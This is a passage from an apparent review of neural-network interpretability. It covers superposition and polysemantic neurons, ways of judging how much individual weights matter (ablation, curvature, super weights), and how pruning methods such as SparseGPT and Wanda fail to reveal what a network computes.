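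Pretrained language models show similar redundancy. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. In 28 cases, replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the first-step question made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of these cases, either of two groups with no shared neurons could produce the change. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

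In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) partly answer the worry about uniqueness. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, using common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the extraction method had picked different parts of the same redundant mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable, so this answer does not hold in general.

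Some philosophers would not expect a network to have a unique explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that scientists often need several overlapping models of one system, each suited to a different purpose. That is a good reason to accept descriptions at different levels of detail, but a weaker reason to accept the multiple explanations in the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the type of explanation constant. They allow that a non-unique explanation may still be useful if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it.

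### What equivalent networks have in common

A claim about what a network computes should hold for every equivalent setting of its weights. The claim "w₁ times w₂ is 1" meets this requirement, unlike "w₁ is small". For a ReLU neuron, we can safely interpret the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, as long as the claim does not depend on the neuron's place in the layer. For an attention head, we can interpret the product of the query and key matrices (with the rotation between them if the model uses rotary encoding) and the product of the value and output matrices. For the unembedding, we can interpret the differences between tokens' weight vectors. A weight multiplied by its slope is also the same in all three rows of the rescaling table.

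The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extends this approach to a whole one-layer transformer. It multiplies the matrices between distant parts of the network and calls the resulting connections virtual weights. Virtual weights do not depend on how the network divides a connection among its matrices. However, some large virtual weights are still useless or harmful to the network's predictions, because many features have to share the same few dimensions.

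## Why does one neuron or weight serve several purposes at once?

The sharing is easiest to see in single neurons. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for a common property by generating images that strongly excite the neuron. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing that cats and cars share. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

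*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in another image classifier, ResNet50. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall birds and combination locks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a language-model neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such neurons are not rare. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

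A polysemantic neuron makes the weights attached to it ambiguous. The weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a neuron in the next layer multiplies the activation by the same number whether a cat or a car produced it. The ambiguity is worse if the next neuron also has several meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that one weight between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

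### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues found a suggestive case in InceptionV1. One layer has a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so difficulty telling them apart can't explain the mixing. Sharing neurons means the network needs fewer of them, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

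A network layer can represent more features than it has neurons because the features' directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. When one feature is active, however, features with overlapping directions seem slightly active too. This interference matters less if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs. For example, most words in a text do not refer to any given person, and most parts of a photograph do not contain a dog's head.

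Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore built a toy model in which they chose the features themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with a probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n numbers into a smaller number m of hidden values, h, and the same matrix, turned on its side, tries to recover the originals:

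h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, with a larger multiplier for features the researchers designated as more important.

In one experiment, the model had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, representing more features than dimensions never helped the model, however sparse the features were.

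The changes between arrangements were abrupt. Elhage and colleagues could calculate the exact loss of each arrangement for two features and a single dimension, and the best one switched suddenly from ignoring a feature to storing both in opposite directions. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the average settled at two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues also argue that at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Their argument uses results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

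*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar toy models on 1,000 features that differed in frequency. The models tended to represent the more frequent features better, and most features were either almost fully represented or almost absent. Changing the weight decay reliably changed how many features the models stored.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest version of the pentagon is a triangle. If three features are equally important and equally sparse, the best way to fit them into two dimensions is to point their directions 120 degrees apart. The matrix W is then:

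| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second hidden unit | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The hidden values are then (1, 0). To read each feature back, the model takes the dot product of the hidden values with that feature's column, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input. The model recovers feature 2 or feature 3 equally well when only that feature is active.

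If features 1 and 2 are both active, the hidden values are (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model outputs half the true value of each active feature. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the model outputs only zeros.

These mistakes are rare when the features are. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on 13.5 per cent of inputs and two or more coincide on only 0.7 per cent. A model that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each would never confuse them, but it would miss feature 3 on 5 per cent of inputs. The table compares the average loss of three arrangements, assuming that an active feature always has the value 1. (For the ignored feature, the model outputs its average value every time.)

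| Arrangement | Each feature active on 5% of inputs | Each feature active on 50% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 perpendicular, feature 3 ignored | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Feature 1 alone in one dimension, features 2 and 3 opposite in the other | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| Triangle | 0.0039 | 0.56 |

When each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, the triangle's loss is about a twelfth of the loss from ignoring a feature. The triangle remains the best of the three arrangements until each feature is active on a third of inputs. Without the ReLU, the two readings of −0.5 would count as errors whenever a single feature was active, and the triangle's loss at 5 per cent would be 0.079, worse than ignoring feature 3.

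### From shared dimensions to shared weights

The first hidden unit's weights are (1, −0.5, −0.5). If this unit has a value of 0.5, feature 1 may be active at half strength, or features 1 and 2 may both be active at full strength. We can distinguish these cases only by checking the second hidden unit's value.

Individual weights are no easier to assign to a single feature. The −0.5 in the middle of the row connects feature 2 to the first hidden unit, but it affects the readings of all three features. If we set it to zero, feature 2 on its own comes out as 0.75 instead of 1. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the reading for feature 1 rises from 0.5 to 1. When features 2 and 3 are active together, the reading for feature 2 falls to 0 and the reading for feature 3 falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The weight's value is also partly arbitrary, because rotating all three directions by a quarter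 turn changes the row to (0, −0.87, 0.87) and leaves every output the same.

Any later neuron that uses these hidden values has the same problem, because its two incoming weights cannot set its responses to three features independently. Suppose we want a neuron in the next layer to respond with a strength of 1 to each of features 1 and 2. Its weights must then be 1 and 1.73. The three columns of W add up to zero, so the neuron's three responses must too. Its response to feature 3 is therefore −2, whether or not that is useful.

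If features share dimensions, they also share the entries of every matrix that writes or reads them. In a transformer, this includes all the matrices that connect attention heads and MLP layers to the residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this weight superposition in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Unwanted connections like the −2 are known as interference weights.

Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained models to output the absolute value of each input, which a network can calculate as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons per feature. A model with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. In models with 100 features and only 40 neurons, each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but many neurons served several when the features were sparse.

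Some of these neurons had lopsided weights. For example, a neuron might have incoming weights of 2 and −0.5 from two features, and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 2 to the corresponding outputs. Along each feature's own path, the sizes of the weights multiply to 1, as they should. But the first feature also reaches the second feature's output with a strength of 2 × 2 = 4. Another neuron strongly suppresses the second output whenever this unwanted signal would appear. Someone who examined only that neuron's weights would be unlikely to guess that they correct another neuron's side effect.

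Many neurons in these models had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. The main feature causes almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the other features cause only weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already seen this pattern in language models, where neurons that look interpretable at their strongest activations often respond more weakly to other things.

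Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the conditions for superposition depended considerably on the activation function. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks but are much less sure about the neat geometric shapes.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* similarly attributes the strange neurons in ResNet50 to describing features along the wrong axes. This explanation suits the residual stream better than it suits neurons with their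 own nonlinearity. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, dense features lined up with single neurons, and polysemantic neurons appeared only as the features became sparser.

Chance may also lead one neuron to represent several features. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues studied models with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes put two features closest to the same neuron, and certain kinds of noise or penalties during training then kept them there. They proved this for simplified models and observed it in trained ones. If they are right, widening a network would not be enough to give every neuron a single meaning.

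Bricken and colleagues identified another cause, the loss used to train language models. They had trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, only one of which is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the next token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

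Features that often occur together can merge. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy model six features in three pairs, with the members of each pair always active together. When the features were sparse, the model arranged them in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair collapsed into a single direction that represented only their combined strength. A classifier might merge fur and ears this way, but correlation is a poor explanation for a neuron that responds to cats and cars. The toy models tended to let features interfere with each other when they rarely occurred together, which fits the cars stored among dog neurons.

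*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that polysemanticity, where one unit represents several features, depends on how often those features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. Two independent features that are each active on 90 per cent of inputs have a correlation of zero, but both are active on 81 per cent of inputs. The theory concerns sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break activations down into features, so it may not apply to the neurons of the original network.

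Some features, such as the circle of months, may need more than one dimension. If a neuron's axis points towards January, it responds 0.87 times as strongly to December and February as to January, and half as strongly to November and March. The neuron would seem to have five meanings, although it measures one coordinate of a position in the year. This could explain neurons that respond to families of related things, but it is unlikely to explain a neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. Multidimensional features are also harder to count, because we have to decide whether the circle is one feature or twelve.

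### Evidence from language models

Polysemantic neurons have several possible causes, so finding more of them does not show that a network uses superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets a stricter test with two conditions, neither of which a list of neuron labels establishes: the feature directions are not all perpendicular, and more features can be recovered than there are dimensions.

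Bricken and colleagues came closer to meeting this test. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activations of 512 neurons as combinations of 4,096 features, and argued that the typical feature is interpretable. Superposition predicts more features than neurons, and here there were eight times as many. But the researchers chose the number of features in advance, and used anywhere from 512 to 131,072 in other runs, so 4,096 doesn't measure how many the network contains. They leave open whether the network is really made of these features or the features are just a convenient description.

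Measurements on single neurons are harder to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons that were most active on each class of text in several datasets. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews, the two classes shared more than 60 per cent of these neurons, which the paper takes as a sign of strong polysemanticity. But two random selections of 30 per cent would share about 30 per cent of their neurons, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear in both groups while having only one meaning.

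*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the related objection that a neuron may seem to represent two concepts when it simply responds to one word, such as "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money. The paper tests individual MLP neurons and finds that shared word forms distort the usual measures of superposition. Shared words cannot explain every polysemantic neuron, however, such as one that responds to both citations and Korean text, which have no words in common. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that in three openly available language models, explanations that split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings predicted its activations better than explanations produced in a single pass.

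The most direct evidence about weights comes from the one-layer transformer analyzed in terms of virtual weights in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. It has nearly 17 million direct connections from input tokens to possible next tokens, but the two matrices that produce them contain only about 2 million numbers, so training cannot set each connection separately. The largest connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

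## How can we tell whether a weight matters?

The largest connection from "IN" in that transformer is useless, so searching for large weights will not reliably find the ones that matter. Researchers have devised better measures, mostly to help engineers choose which weights to prune. All of them estimate how much worse the network would perform without a given weight.

### Size and input

A weight multiplies an input, so its effect depends on the input too. A weight of 0.01 on an input of 1,000 adds 10 to a neuron's sum. A weight of 1 is a hundred times larger, but on an input of 0.001 it adds only 0.001.

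The Wanda score (short for "weights and activations"), from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), takes the input into account:

score = |weight| × norm of the input.

The norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text. Wanda compares only weights that lead into the same neuron, so its rankings, unlike rankings by size, don't change when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. If the incoming weights grow, their scores all grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The outgoing weights' scores don't change, because the larger activation makes up for the smaller weights.

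*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared pruning methods by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Deleting the smallest weights routinely gave the worst perplexity. Wanda, another of the methods, kept most models close to their original perplexity, but Falcon 7B's perplexity rose from 19.93 to 85.68.

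The Wanda score also does not account for anything beyond the weight and its input. If a ReLU neuron's other inputs contribute a total of −500, a contribution of 10 through this weight leaves the neuron's output at zero. Even a weight that strongly affects its neuron may not matter, because later layers may not use that neuron's output.

### Curvature

A measure based on the loss would take the later layers into account. The slope is no help, since it is close to zero at the end of training even for essential weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun, Denker and Solla used the curvature instead. The curvature, or second derivative, is the rate at which the slope itself changes as the weight moves. If one weight moves by δ and the others stay where they are,

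change in loss ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ².

Deleting a weight w moves it by δ = −w. Once training has finished, the slope is roughly zero and the first term drops out, leaving what LeCun and colleagues call the weight's saliency:

saliency = ½ × curvature × w².

| Weight | Curvature | Saliency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By this measure the smaller weight is four times as important as the larger one.

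When the two-weight network y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x) fits a target of 1 at x = 1, the saliency of w₁ exactly predicts how much deleting w₁ raises the loss. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² and its curvature with respect to w₁ is 2w₂², so the saliency of w₁ is (w₁w₂)². This equals 1 whenever the network fits the target, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 0.001 and 1,000. Deleting w₁ raises the loss from 0 to 1 in both cases.

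The formula overestimates the loss if we delete both weights. Their saliencies add up to 2, but the loss still rises only to 1, because the output is zero whether we delete one weight or both. LeCun and colleagues left out the terms that describe how pairs of weights interact, since even the digit network with 13,000 parameters has about 84 million pairs. Including the interaction term here would raise the estimate from 2 to 4, making it worse, because the approximation wrongly treats the loss as a parabola all the way to the point of deletion.

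Curvature can also underestimate a weight's importance. A loss of (w − 1)⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, w = 1, so the weight's curvature-based saliency is zero there. But setting w to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1.

### Removing one part at a time

Ablation avoids these approximations by removing part of the network and measuring the damage directly, but the result depends on what replaces the removed part. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that holding neurons in an image classifier at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero.

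A more serious problem arises when parts interact. Suppose a network contains two copies of the same part, either of which is enough on its own, and two other parts that contribute +5 and −5 to one of its outputs.

| | Remove one | Remove the other | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, either of which is enough | No change | No change | The function is lost |
| Contributions of +5 and −5 | Output falls by 5 | Output rises by 5 | No change |

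Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither of two copies matters, and that two parts that cancel each other both do. Removing parts in pairs would correct both mistakes. But any real network has an enormous number of pairs, and this test would still miss a part with three copies, because removing two leaves one working.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found such interactions in a digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network was 94.6 per cent accurate. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing two neurons together did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as we would expect if neurons partly duplicate each other's work. Removing a different neuron lowered overall accuracy by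 25.4 points but improved the recognition of fives by 5.7.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

It seems natural to expect that the neurons with the clearest meanings matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers. They compared a neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most with its average on all the other classes:

selectivity = (highest class average − average on other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average on other classes).

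Morcos and colleagues scored each neuron's selectivity from 0, if it responds equally to all classes, to 1, if it responds to only one. They then silenced neurons one by one and measured the damage to the network. In convolutional networks, they silenced a whole feature map at a time, which is one neuron repeated across the image. For handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so silencing a selective neuron tended to do less harm. They warned that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

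Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hid large losses on individual classes. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 per cent.

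Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts the overall damage, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class fairly well, so the two studies are compatible. The list of damaged classes is also more informative than a single score, because it suggests what the neuron detects. But it doesn't show how the earlier weights detect a bed, or how the later weights use the bed to classify an image as "youth hostel".

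### Self-repair

Removing one part of a network can change what the other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed single attention layers from a language model and found that a later attention layer compensated. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the logit of the correct token and a later layer adds 1. If removing the first layer makes the later one add 3, the total falls only from 4 to 3. The drop of 1 understates the 3 that the first layer was adding.

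This differs from having two copies, because the later layer contributed little while the network was intact. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If this effect weakens when the token's score falls, the weakening can also hide part of the damage.

The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and so favors networks that can work without them. A small ablation effect therefore does not necessarily mean a small role in the intact network.

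### Super weights

Despite all this redundancy, a single weight in a large language model can matter a great deal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero made the model produce gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest of the others, including some larger than it.

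| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned a probability of 81.4 per cent to "cold". Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

Yu and colleagues found super weights in several model families, usually no more than three per model and never more than six. All were in an MLP layer's output matrix, most often near the start of the network. A super weight multiplies an already large input and adds an enormous value to one dimension of the residual stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the value persists through the network. Super weights are also easy to locate, because if one input to the matrix and one of its outputs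 both spike, the weight connecting them is the likely cause.

The huge activation explains only part of the super weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, recovering about 42 per cent of the loss. That figure warrants caution because the reported scores on two of the seven tasks match the intact model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model whose perplexity was still above 700.

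Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. Deleting two weights from OLMo-7B, for example, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Yet its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. How important a weight seems can therefore depend heavily on the test, in this case because a model can rank four answers fairly well even when it can no longer write.

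Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix in five other models, and almost nothing changed. This shows that size is a poor way to find super weights. Those models may still have some, because the researchers did not look for activation spikes in them.

They also trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Training 4,096 weights this way lowered accuracy on the science questions from about 61 per cent to 26 per cent, close to guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64 per cent instead, though they ran this comparison only once. They conclude that a weight can be vital at its present value and still be a bad choice for training. The experiment supports this less directly than they suggest, because they picked the weights by size, and they had found by deleting weights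 that large ones are often unimportant.

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports finding candidate super weights in every such model tested. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when they were deleted. Its super weights were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) had already identified as critical. Wesel suggests that spreading computation among experts usually prevents any one weight from becoming indispensable, but did not test this explanation.

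### What one super weight does

Yu and colleagues list the super weight of a later model, Llama-2-7B, as the connection from neuron 7890 in an early MLP layer to dimension 2533 of the residual stream. Li, Jiang and colleagues examined the same neuron and dimension in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) while studying why language models direct so much attention to the first token, even when it has little meaning.

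They trace the effect to the way attention averages information. Every later token receives a blend of its own content and that of the tokens before it, but the first token has nothing to blend with, so its vector varies more than the others. Neuron 7890 has unusually large incoming weights that match this unblended vector, so it fires strongly on the first token and hardly at all on the rest. Most of its outgoing weights are close to zero, but a few large ones send the signal into a handful of dimensions, including 2533. Heads in the next layer then attend to the resulting lopsided vector.

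To test the first step, Li and colleagues prevented a token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token. It then began to attract heavy attention as well. Exaggerating the token's differences from the average had the same effect, but enlarging its whole vector did not.

Two other papers give similar accounts of the huge activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes them to a few early MLP layers that greatly amplify any token whose vector points in a particular direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single input channel, whose position is fixed in each model.

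We can therefore say that this super weight carries a signal that marks the first token, but that description is incomplete. It does not explain why losing the signal makes "the" more likely than "cold", and Yu and colleagues' attempt to restore the activation suggests that the weight also has other effects.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long used lesions, or damage to parts of the brain, to infer what those parts do. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried the method on a system that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

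Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. An experimenter who knew nothing about computers might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion grossly misleading, because the transistors perform small general operations, such as a step in adding two numbers. The lesion results were accurate, but they classified the transistors by game, and nothing in the chip's design corresponds to a game.

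The comparison is open to reasonable objections. Engineers designed the chip, and it has little of the redundancy found in brains and trained networks. Jonas and Kording also acknowledge that brains are slower, analogue and far more parallel. Checking whether a game starts is also a crude test. A careful experimenter would choose simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers, and look at how the result went wrong. Zhou and colleagues' work supports this objection, since they learned much more from accuracy on each class than from the overall score. But an experimenter who tests addition must already suspect that the chip contains an adder, and needs a source other than the lesions for that idea, although lesions can then check it.

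In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording made a similar complaint about neural networks. Researchers remove units, visualise them and measure how sensitive the outputs are to changes, but the pair wrote that nobody who knows these methods would claim they provide a good understanding of an image classifier or a language model.

The importance of a weight is a number, such as the rise in the loss when we delete it. That number is enough for an engineer who only wants a smaller network. To explain the weight's function, we have to describe what it receives, what it passes on and what the rest of the network does with the result. Yu and colleagues measured the importance of a super weight by deleting it and rerunning their tests, but Li and colleagues had to follow a signal through several layers to explain part of what a super weight does.

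## Why does removing near-zero weights not reveal what the network computes?

Pruning a network, which means deleting the weights that hardly matter, has worked well for making networks smaller but much less well for explaining them. Engineers have pruned networks since about 1990, and they can often remove most of the weights without losing accuracy. The remaining weights ought then to contain the whole computation, so studying them is an obvious way to try to understand the network.

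### Pruning and retraining

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, deletes the weights closest to zero. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) applied it to image classifiers. They trained a network, set a threshold for each layer based on how widely its weights were spread, and deleted every weight whose magnitude was below the threshold. They then retrained the surviving weights, starting from their trained values, while holding the deleted ones at zero. They could repeat the pruning and retraining to remove more weights.

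| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (digits) | 267,000 | 22,000 | 1.64% | 1.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

These results depended on retraining. Without it, Han and colleagues could remove only about half of AlexNet's weights before accuracy fell. With a single round of pruning and retraining they could remove 80 per cent, and with repeated rounds 89 per cent. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

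The totals also hide large differences between layers. One layer of VGG-16 held 103 million of the network's 138 million weights and accounted for more than three-quarters of the deletions. The first layer of AlexNet, which receives the image, kept 84 per cent of its weights.

### Lottery tickets

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), by Frankle and Carbin, changed what happens to the surviving weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, set out the procedure as follows:

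1. Give the network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights in each layer.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train again with the deleted weights held at zero, and repeat from step 3 if necessary.

According to Zhou and colleagues, small networks lost no accuracy even when this procedure removed between 95 and 99.5 per cent of their weights. But the pruned network trained poorly if the remaining weights received new random values in step 4. Frankle and Carbin concluded that the original network contained a small subnetwork with lucky starting values, which they called a winning ticket.

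Zhou and colleagues found that the starting values of the remaining weights helped training mainly through their signs. When they gave every remaining weight in a layer the same size, the network still trained well as long as each weight kept its original sign. Freezing the deleted weights at their starting values instead of at zero usually made the results worse. Their explanation is that training had already been moving many of these weights towards zero, and deleting them completed that change. Choosing which weights to delete is therefore a kind of training.

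The original procedure did not work for large image classifiers. Later versions reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values.

### Pruning language models in one pass

Repeated retraining often takes too much computation for large models, as *MOONSHOT* (2026) notes, so most researchers who prune language models look for methods that need no retraining. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) pruned each layer separately. They recorded a layer's inputs on 128 passages of web text, then looked for a weight matrix with many zeros that produced nearly the same outputs from those inputs. Whenever their method deletes a weight, it adjusts other weights of the same neuron to compensate.

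Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 on two inputs that usually rise and fall together. Each input has an average square of 1, and the average of their product is 0.9. Deleting the 0.3 causes an average squared error of 0.09 in the neuron's sum. If we also raise the 0.5 to 0.77, the error falls to 0.017, because the first input can stand in for most of the second.

Frantar and Alistarh's method removed half of the 175 billion weights in the language model OPT-175B, and the model's perplexity went from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement. When they simply deleted the half closest to zero, perplexity rose to about 43,000. Their method could remove 60 per cent of the weights, more than 100 billion, with little increase in perplexity. It worked less well on smaller models. Removing half of OPT-125M's 125 million weights raised its perplexity from 27.66 to 36.85.

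Wanda, the method that scores each weight by its size and its input, leaves the surviving weights exactly as they were. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* compares the three methods on seven tasks after removing half the weights in nearly all of each model's matrices:

| Average accuracy | Intact | Smallest weights removed | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
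| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

These models are several years old, but the methods are still in use. *ROSE* (2026) is a modified version of SparseGPT, and other recent methods remove different shares of the weights from different layers. *CAST* (2025) reports that language models pruned without retraining still often do worse than the originals on complex language and reasoning tasks. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) discusses a 2025 comparison on image models and a small language model, in which pruning all at once worked better until a large share of the weights was removed, after which gradual pruning worked better. With a fixed amount of retraining, the change came at about 80 per cent of the weights removed.

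Hardware also affects which weights are removed. According to *SparseDecoding* (2026), scattered zeros use a chip inefficiently because the program has to look up where the remaining weights are. A common compromise keeps exactly two weights in every group of four neighbours. For LLaMA-7B, this pattern lowered Wanda's average accuracy from 54.2 to 48.5 per cent. The pattern also makes a weight's survival depend on its neighbours, whose order in the matrix is often arbitrary.

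### Billions of survivors

Removing half of a model's 7 billion weights leaves 3.5 billion, which would take about 111 years to read at one per second without a break. Removing 60 per cent of OPT-175B's weights still leaves about 70 billion.

Individual neurons remain complicated too. Wanda removes the same share of every neuron's incoming weights, so when it removes half, a neuron with 1,000 inputs keeps 500. Even in Han and colleagues' digit classifier, which lost 92 per cent of its weights, a neuron in the first layer kept an average of about 63 connections to pixels.

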